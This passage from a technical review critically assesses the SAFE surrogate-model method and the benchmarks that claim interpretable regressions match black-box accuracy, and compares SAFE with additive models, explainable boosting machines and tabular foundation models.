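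For comparison, they fitted a small decision tree and a linear model to the ensemble's predictions. The table shows how much each model's Poisson deviance, an error measure for counts, exceeded the ensemble's, and how much of the variation in the ensemble's predictions each model reproduced ($R^2$). The last two columns are for one Australian portfolio, ausprivauto.

| Model | Extra error, average | $R^2$, average | Extra error, ausprivauto | $R^2$, ausprivauto |
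|---|---|---|---|---|
| maidrr | 0.64% | 0.90 | 0.10% | 0.86 |
| Decision tree | 1.97% | 0.78 | 0.25% | 0.75 |
| Linear model | 4.79% | 0.75 | 0.22% | 0.89 |

On ausprivauto, the linear model explained the ensemble better than maidrr did because it copied the ensemble more closely, but it was a worse replacement because it predicted claims less well.

On average, maidrr performed better than its two rivals, but the comparison was a weak one. Both rivals were trained on the ensemble's predictions, while maidrr's regression was trained on real claims, and no plain model was fitted directly to the claims. Henckaerts and colleagues describe cross-validation for tuning but no separate test data for the final comparison. The percentages look small partly because claims are rare and mostly due to chance, so every model has a large error that it cannot reduce.

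### Why use a supervisor at all?

Analysts can learn one curve per variable without any black box. Generalised additive models (GAMs), which Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced in the 1980s, have the form

$$g(E[y])=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j),$$

where $g$ is a fixed function (the log-odds for a two-class problem) and the data determine each curve $f_j$, usually a spline. All the curves are fitted to the outcomes together. SAFE and xspliner instead take each curve from a model that was trying to do something else, such as exploiting interactions.

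*InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) introduced Microsoft's version, the explainable boosting machine (EBM). It builds each $f_j$ from small trees, cycling through the variables one at a time and making a very small correction at each turn. It can also add terms for pairs of variables. It predicts by looking up one number per term and adding them. On census income data, the EBM and a leading boosted ensemble both had an AUC of 0.928, compared with 0.907 for logistic regression.

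SAFE's own benchmark makes the question more pressing. The boosted supervisors that Gosiewska and Biecek used had trees with only one split. Each such tree depends on one variable, so on the log-odds scale the whole ensemble is a sum of one step function per variable. It was already a GAM, and an analyst could have plotted its curves and read them. The preprint counts four parameters per tree, which makes the default ensemble of 100 trees a model with 400 parameters, but for data with ten variables those parameters amount to at most ten plots. (The benchmark also used support vector machines as supervisors, and those are genuine black boxes.)

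One argument Gosiewska and Biecek make for SAFE is that any model can be the supervisor, so the analyst can choose whichever fits the data best. This is useful to a bank that already has a good black box and wants a simpler model based on it. Otherwise it is less useful than it seems, because when a black box outperforms a GAM, the reason is usually that it captures interactions, which SAFE discards.

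The other argument for SAFE is that it ends in an ordinary regression, for which statisticians have many established diagnostics. This argument had some force against EBMs. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (Fang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard way of measuring uncertainty in an EBM's curves, refitting the model on many resampled data sets, as slow and justified only heuristically. It modifies the algorithm to average its trees instead of summing them, and derives confidence intervals for each curve using an amount of computation that doesn't grow with the number of rows. The theory assumes that the true effects have no sudden jumps, which rules out the cases that suit SAFE best. But a GAM is still the safer choice for measuring uncertainty, because classical GAMs have had confidence intervals for decades and SAFE's regression output doesn't account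 for the search for cuts.

SAFE's main advantage over these models is brevity. An EBM usually allows up to 255 or 511 bins per variable, so readers need plots or a computer to use its curves, whereas SAFE can reduce a variable to one or two coefficients. An analyst can also use an EBM as SAFE's supervisor and check each of SAFE's cuts against the EBM's readable curves before fitting the regression.

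## How much accuracy the simpler model keeps

In 2019, Gosiewska and colleagues first tested how well SAFE's short models predict, using 11 data sets, six for classification and five for regression, with xgboost (a widely used boosted ensemble) as the supervisor. For classification, they tried two glass boxes, logistic regression and a decision tree, and scored both on AUC and accuracy. The refined model beat the plain one in 22 of the 24 comparisons and also beat the supervisor in 14. Both exceptions came from logistic regression on a blood-donation data set. (The preprint gives 0.668 as both the AUC and the accuracy of that refined model, so one may be a copying error.) In regression, SAFE reduced the plain model's mean squared error on all five data sets, by a factor of between 1.3 and 105.

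SIMULD2, one of the six classification data sets, is the artificial one with steps at −3 and 2.5 and 40 categories that form three groups. The plain logistic regression got 73.6% of the test rows right, the supervisor 96.0% and the refined regression 97.6%. A refined model can beat its supervisor because it has much less to estimate. With 500 rows and 40 categories, each category has only about a dozen rows, so the plain regression's 39 category coefficients are noisy. Its single slope also can't follow the steps. The supervisor captures the steps, but its many trees also fit some of the noise. The refined regression has only five coefficients, each estimated from a large share of the rows.

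The refined model beats the supervisor only narrowly, though. All three accuracies are consistent with a test set of 125 rows, which would be a quarter of the data, scikit-learn's default fraction. If the test set was that size, the refined model got two more rows right than the supervisor.

The 2019 tests were also biased towards the refined model, as Gosiewska and colleagues admit. They used a single split into training and test data, tried 25 penalties between 0.01 and 10, and kept the one that gave the best refined model on the test data. The best of 25 scores is partly due to luck, and they scored the plain model only once. They worried that cross-validation would select a different penalty in each fold, leaving no single best penalty to report. But a benchmark doesn't need a single penalty, because researchers can choose it again within each training set and score the whole procedure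 on rows not used to choose it.

### The 2020 benchmark

A year later, Gosiewska and Biecek fixed both problems. They took 30 two-class data sets without missing values from OpenML100, a public collection for testing classifiers, and used ten train/test splits for each. They set the penalty with a formula (the MBIC) instead of tuning it on test data. The three supervisors were a boosted ensemble with default settings, another tuned over 20 random settings, and a support vector machine (SVM), which separates the classes with a curved boundary that depends on a subset of the rows. Both the plain and the refined models were logistic regressions.

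Gosiewska and Biecek then compared the AUCs of the supervisors and the refined models with Wilcoxon rank-sum tests. The p-values were 0.458 for default boosting, 0.119 for tuned boosting and 0.109 for the SVM, all above the usual 0.05 threshold. In other tests, the refined models were significantly more interpretable. They concluded that SAFE does not significantly reduce the AUC and that it "lifted the interpretability-performance trade-off".

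Their table of average AUCs supports that conclusion much less strongly. The counts below come from that table but do not appear in the preprint. The averages are given to two decimal places, so "equal" means equal after rounding.

| Supervisor | Refined model against supervisor: higher / equal / lower | Refined model against plain model: higher / equal / lower |
|---|---|---|
| Boosting, default | 6 / 8 / 16 | 9 / 3 / 18 |
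| Boosting, tuned | 0 / 8 / 22 | 9 / 6 / 15 |
| SVM | 7 / 3 / 20 | 9 / 3 / 18 |

With tuned boosting, the strongest supervisor overall, the refined model never beat the boosted model. The median loss was 0.01. The mean was 0.04 because of three large losses that make up more than half of the total: 0.26 on tic-tac-toe, 0.21 on scene and 0.14 on gina_agnostic.

SAFE looks worse when compared with the plain model. Averaged over all 30 data sets, plain logistic regression was 0.03 below tuned boosting and SAFE's refined model was 0.04 below. Plain logistic regression matched or beat tuned boosting on 14 of the data sets, so on almost half of them SAFE had no lost accuracy to recover. This result also supports the view, shared by Rudin, that complex models often have no advantage on tabular data.

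On the seven data sets where tuned boosting led the plain model by at least 0.04, SAFE's refined model recovered about half of the lead, ranging from none of it on mozilla4 to all of it on wdbc. An analyst who fitted both the plain and refined regressions and kept the better one for each data set would score about 0.014 below tuned boosting on average. That figure is slightly optimistic, because the better model is chosen by its test score. This seems the fairest case for SAFE in the benchmark, since the refined model takes little extra work to try and the analyst can discard it when it scores worse.

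### Why the test found no difference

A rank-sum test ranks all the AUCs together and checks whether one group tends to rank lower, ignoring which AUCs belong to the same data set. Some tasks in the benchmark are nearly impossible and others trivial, so the AUCs range from about 0.5 to 1, and this spread hides losses of 0.01 or 0.05. If SAFE lowered the AUC by exactly 0.01 on every data set, the test would almost certainly fail to detect it.

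The sign test, the simplest paired test, counts how many data sets each model wins. If the refined model and the tuned supervisor were equally likely to win, the refined model would lose all 22 untied comparisons less than once in a million times. Even if it had narrowly won all eight of the rounded ties, the p-value would be about 0.02.

A paired test with a high p-value wouldn't have shown equality either, since any test can miss a real difference when the data are few or noisy. To support a claim of equality, researchers need an equivalence test, in which they decide in advance how large a difference would matter and then show that the true difference is very probably smaller. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) uses a margin of 0.005 in AUC. On one set of predictors, an explainable boosting machine (the additive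 model built from small trees) scored 0.8430, compared with 0.8439 for CatBoost, a boosted ensemble. The explainable boosting machine trailed no rival by more than the margin. SAFE's mean loss to tuned boosting, 0.038, is more than seven times that margin.

### Three telling data sets

| Data set | Plain | Tuned boosting | Refined from boosting | SVM | Refined from SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
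| electricity | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| monks-problems-1 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| tic-tac-toe | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

SAFE works as intended on the Electricity dataset, where the task is to predict whether a power price will rise or fall. The plain regression can't fit the nonlinear relationships in the data and trails the supervisor by 0.17. The refined regression recovers 0.11 of that gap. The remaining 0.06 was probably lost when SAFE reduced detailed curves to a few intervals.

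Monks-problems-1 is an artificial dataset in which the answer is yes if the first two attributes match or if the fifth has the value 1. The match is a pure interaction, since neither attribute alone helps predict the answer. The SVM learned the rule perfectly, but the interaction doesn't show up in one-variable profiles, so SAFE could not transfer it to the simpler model. A model that used only the fifth attribute would have an AUC of about 0.75, and every model in the table except the SVM scored close to that.

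The tic-tac-toe data describe finished boards, and the task is to tell whether crosses won. Each of the nine squares contains a cross, a nought or nothing. Plain logistic regression ranks the boards almost perfectly by giving each symbol on each square its own weight. It does this without interactions, so their absence can't explain why the refined regression does worse. SAFE probably merged two of the three categories on some squares, such as noughts and blanks, so the refined regression could no longer tell them apart. The AIC step in rSAFE, which can keep a variable's original version, would probably have prevented this, but the procedure in the preprint doesn't include it.

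Some of SAFE's worst results come from data that a modern benchmark would leave out. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) checked 1,053 data sets from earlier benchmarks by hand and kept 51, rejecting duplicates, tasks generated by a fixed rule and data from images, among others. It kept only 9 of the 72 data sets in a suite by the creators of OpenML100. Among the data sets used to test SAFE, tic-tac-toe follows a fixed rule, scene comes from photographs and gina_agnostic comes from handwritten digits. Without those three, the refined model still trails tuned boosting, but by a mean of 0.02 instead of 0.04, and it moves slightly ahead of the plain model, by a little over 0.005.

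### Two choices that flatter SAFE

Gosiewska and Biecek tuned the number of trees in the supervisor, a boosted ensemble, along with each tree's weight and the share of rows used to train it. But they limited every tree to one split, so the supervisor could not model interactions. On monks-problems-1 it scored 0.72, while the SVM scored 1.00. Deeper trees would probably have raised the supervisor's score on such data, leaving the refined model, which can't use interactions, further behind.

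The same choice makes the losses to boosting easier to interpret. Because such an ensemble is additive, a logistic regression with enough cuts could reproduce it. So when the refined model falls behind a boosted supervisor in this benchmark, the cause must be useful information lost in the intervals and merged categories, not lost interactions.

A related problem is that the interpretability score exaggerates the gap between the refined credit model and the boosted ensemble. Gosiewska and Biecek define the score as one divided by the number of parameters. A default ensemble has 400 parameters (a variable, a threshold and two output values for each tree), so it scores 1/400. The refined model has 25 coefficients and scores 1/25, which makes it 16 times as interpretable by this measure. But the ensemble reduces to one plot per variable and has the same form as the refined model, although the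 refined model has fewer steps and is easier to write down.

For SVMs, the score uses the number of support vectors, the rows that determine the boundary. This is a reasonable way to show that an SVM is unreadable, but support vectors and regression coefficients are not comparable units. Gosiewska and Biecek took the general idea from Bertsimas and colleagues, who warn that interpretability is even harder to quantify than to define.

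The interpretability tests also compare refined models only with their supervisors. Plain logistic regression is readable too, and it had a slightly higher average AUC in this benchmark, so moving from a boosted ensemble to a plain regression would look like a "lift" on the same chart. To show that SAFE itself lifts the trade-off, the refined models would have to beat plain models of similar length.

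### The hotel example

In a post on R-bloggers, Gosiewska, Kozak and Biecek use SAFE to predict which hotel bookings customers will cancel. The SAFE-refined logistic regression had a test AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.5 for the plain one, and used 22 variables instead of 26.

It is strange for a regression with 26 variables to have an AUC no better than guessing, because at least some of the variables, such as whether the customer paid a deposit, should help to predict cancellations. The plain model probably failed for a technical reason, such as unstable coefficients for rare categories. Merging categories is a legitimate fix for that, but shrinking the coefficients or grouping the rare categories by hand might have worked as well. The example therefore shows that SAFE can fix a regression that has gone wrong. It is weaker evidence of how much accuracy a simpler model loses, which depends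 on how far 0.68 is below the random forest's AUC on the same test bookings.

### Where the trade-off stands in 2026

More recent studies use stronger models on both sides. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026) compared seven kinds of generalised additive model with seven common alternatives on 20 data sets, in 68,500 runs. They found "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability. This is a modest claim, because an additive model only has to match a black box on a few data sets to rule out a strict trade-off. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) accept the evidence but call the study's scope restricted.

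Billa and colleagues tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets. In regression, the methods ranked in a clear order, with explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression (which searches for a formula) at the top. In classification, they found no stable order, and the properties of a data set did little to predict which method would perform best. A bank that wants a readable classifier therefore has good reason to try several, whatever their average results.

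Additive models with terms for pairs of variables can also compete with black boxes. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, ran such a model on 300 data sets. Without any tuning, it ranked 7th of 32 methods in classification and 11th of 29 in regression. A version without pairs did worse on every data set they tried, which suggests that SAFE loses accuracy by treating variables one at a time. But 20 variables have 190 pairs, and few readers would examine a surface for each one.

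Dimitriadis and colleagues also tested their model on data from regions that the training data didn't cover. On 22 regression data sets, it usually lost less accuracy than LightGBM, a leading boosted ensemble. The average advantage was 0.25 in $R^2$, although two data sets contributed much of it, and the median was about 0.12. Ordinary benchmarks, including SAFE's, can't measure this benefit because their training and test rows come from the same source. SAFE may not share the advantage, which could come from the other model's smooth curves, because SAFE produces steps.

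The black boxes have improved even more. The strongest are now tabular foundation models, which developers train in advance on huge numbers of mostly artificial tables. Such a model can use the rows with known outcomes in a new table to predict the rest without further training. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 99 entries on TabArena's 51 data sets. Each entry has an Elo rating, as in chess, based on how often it beats the others. A 400-point lead means an expected win rate of 91%, and a random forest with default settings has 1,000 points by definition. The results also include the average percentage by which switching to the best method on each data set would reduce an entry's error.

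| Method | Classification: Elo | Classification: possible error reduction | Regression: Elo | Regression: possible error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2 (foundation model) | 1,929 | 4% | 2,269 | 1% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,416 | 19% | 1,515 | 11% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1,302 | 22% | 1,150 | 16% |
| Linear or logistic regression | 1,070 | 32% | 435 | 39% |

(LimiX-2 ran with default settings, and the other three are tuned and average several versions of the model.)

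In classification, the explainable boosting machine is close to boosted trees. The ratings imply that LightGBM would beat it on about two data sets in three, and their possible error reductions are similar, at 19% and 22%. Yet LimiX-2 would beat the explainable boosting machine on about 97% of data sets, so being close to boosted trees is weaker evidence than it was five years ago that a readable model loses very little accuracy. In regression, glass-box models are further behind, and even LightGBM would beat the explainable boosting machine on nearly nine data sets in ten. Readable models are therefore less accurate on average, and foundation models have widened the gap.

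Elo ratings exaggerate the practical difference because a tiny win counts as much as a big one. *TabTune* (2025) puts the typical advantage of foundation models over boosted trees at 2 to 4 percentage points of accuracy. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports average scores of 0.854 for TabPFN, a foundation model, and 0.828 for xgboost on 49 classification data sets. Its 95% confidence interval for the paired difference runs from 0.010 to 0.047. SAFE's benchmark should have included this kind of estimate. Whether a few points matter depends on the application. In lending they could be worth a lot of money, but a bank that must justify each rejection may still prefer an interpretable model.

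On some data sets, the simpler model can be about as accurate as the complex one. In the cardiovascular screening study, the foundation model TabICL scored 0.8440, only 0.001 more than the explainable boosting machine. TabICL took 19 minutes on a graphics processor to generate predictions for 88,413 people, while the explainable boosting machine took a tenth of a second. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025), a review of 143 papers, found that neither type of model consistently outperformed the other, although neural networks tended to do better with more rows and more predictors.

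SAFE is not among the entries on TabArena. Its refined models would probably rank below an explainable boosting machine, because their curves are coarser and they have no terms for pairs of features. In the 2020 benchmark, they were no better on average than plain logistic regression. A foundation model could serve as SAFE's supervisor, since any model that returns a number can, and it might place the cuts better than a boosted ensemble does. The refined model would still lose any advantage that the foundation model gets from interactions. A foundation model can also produce the additive model itself. GAMformer (2024), which *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes as the first foundation model of this kind, estimates all the curves of an additive model in a single pass over the data.
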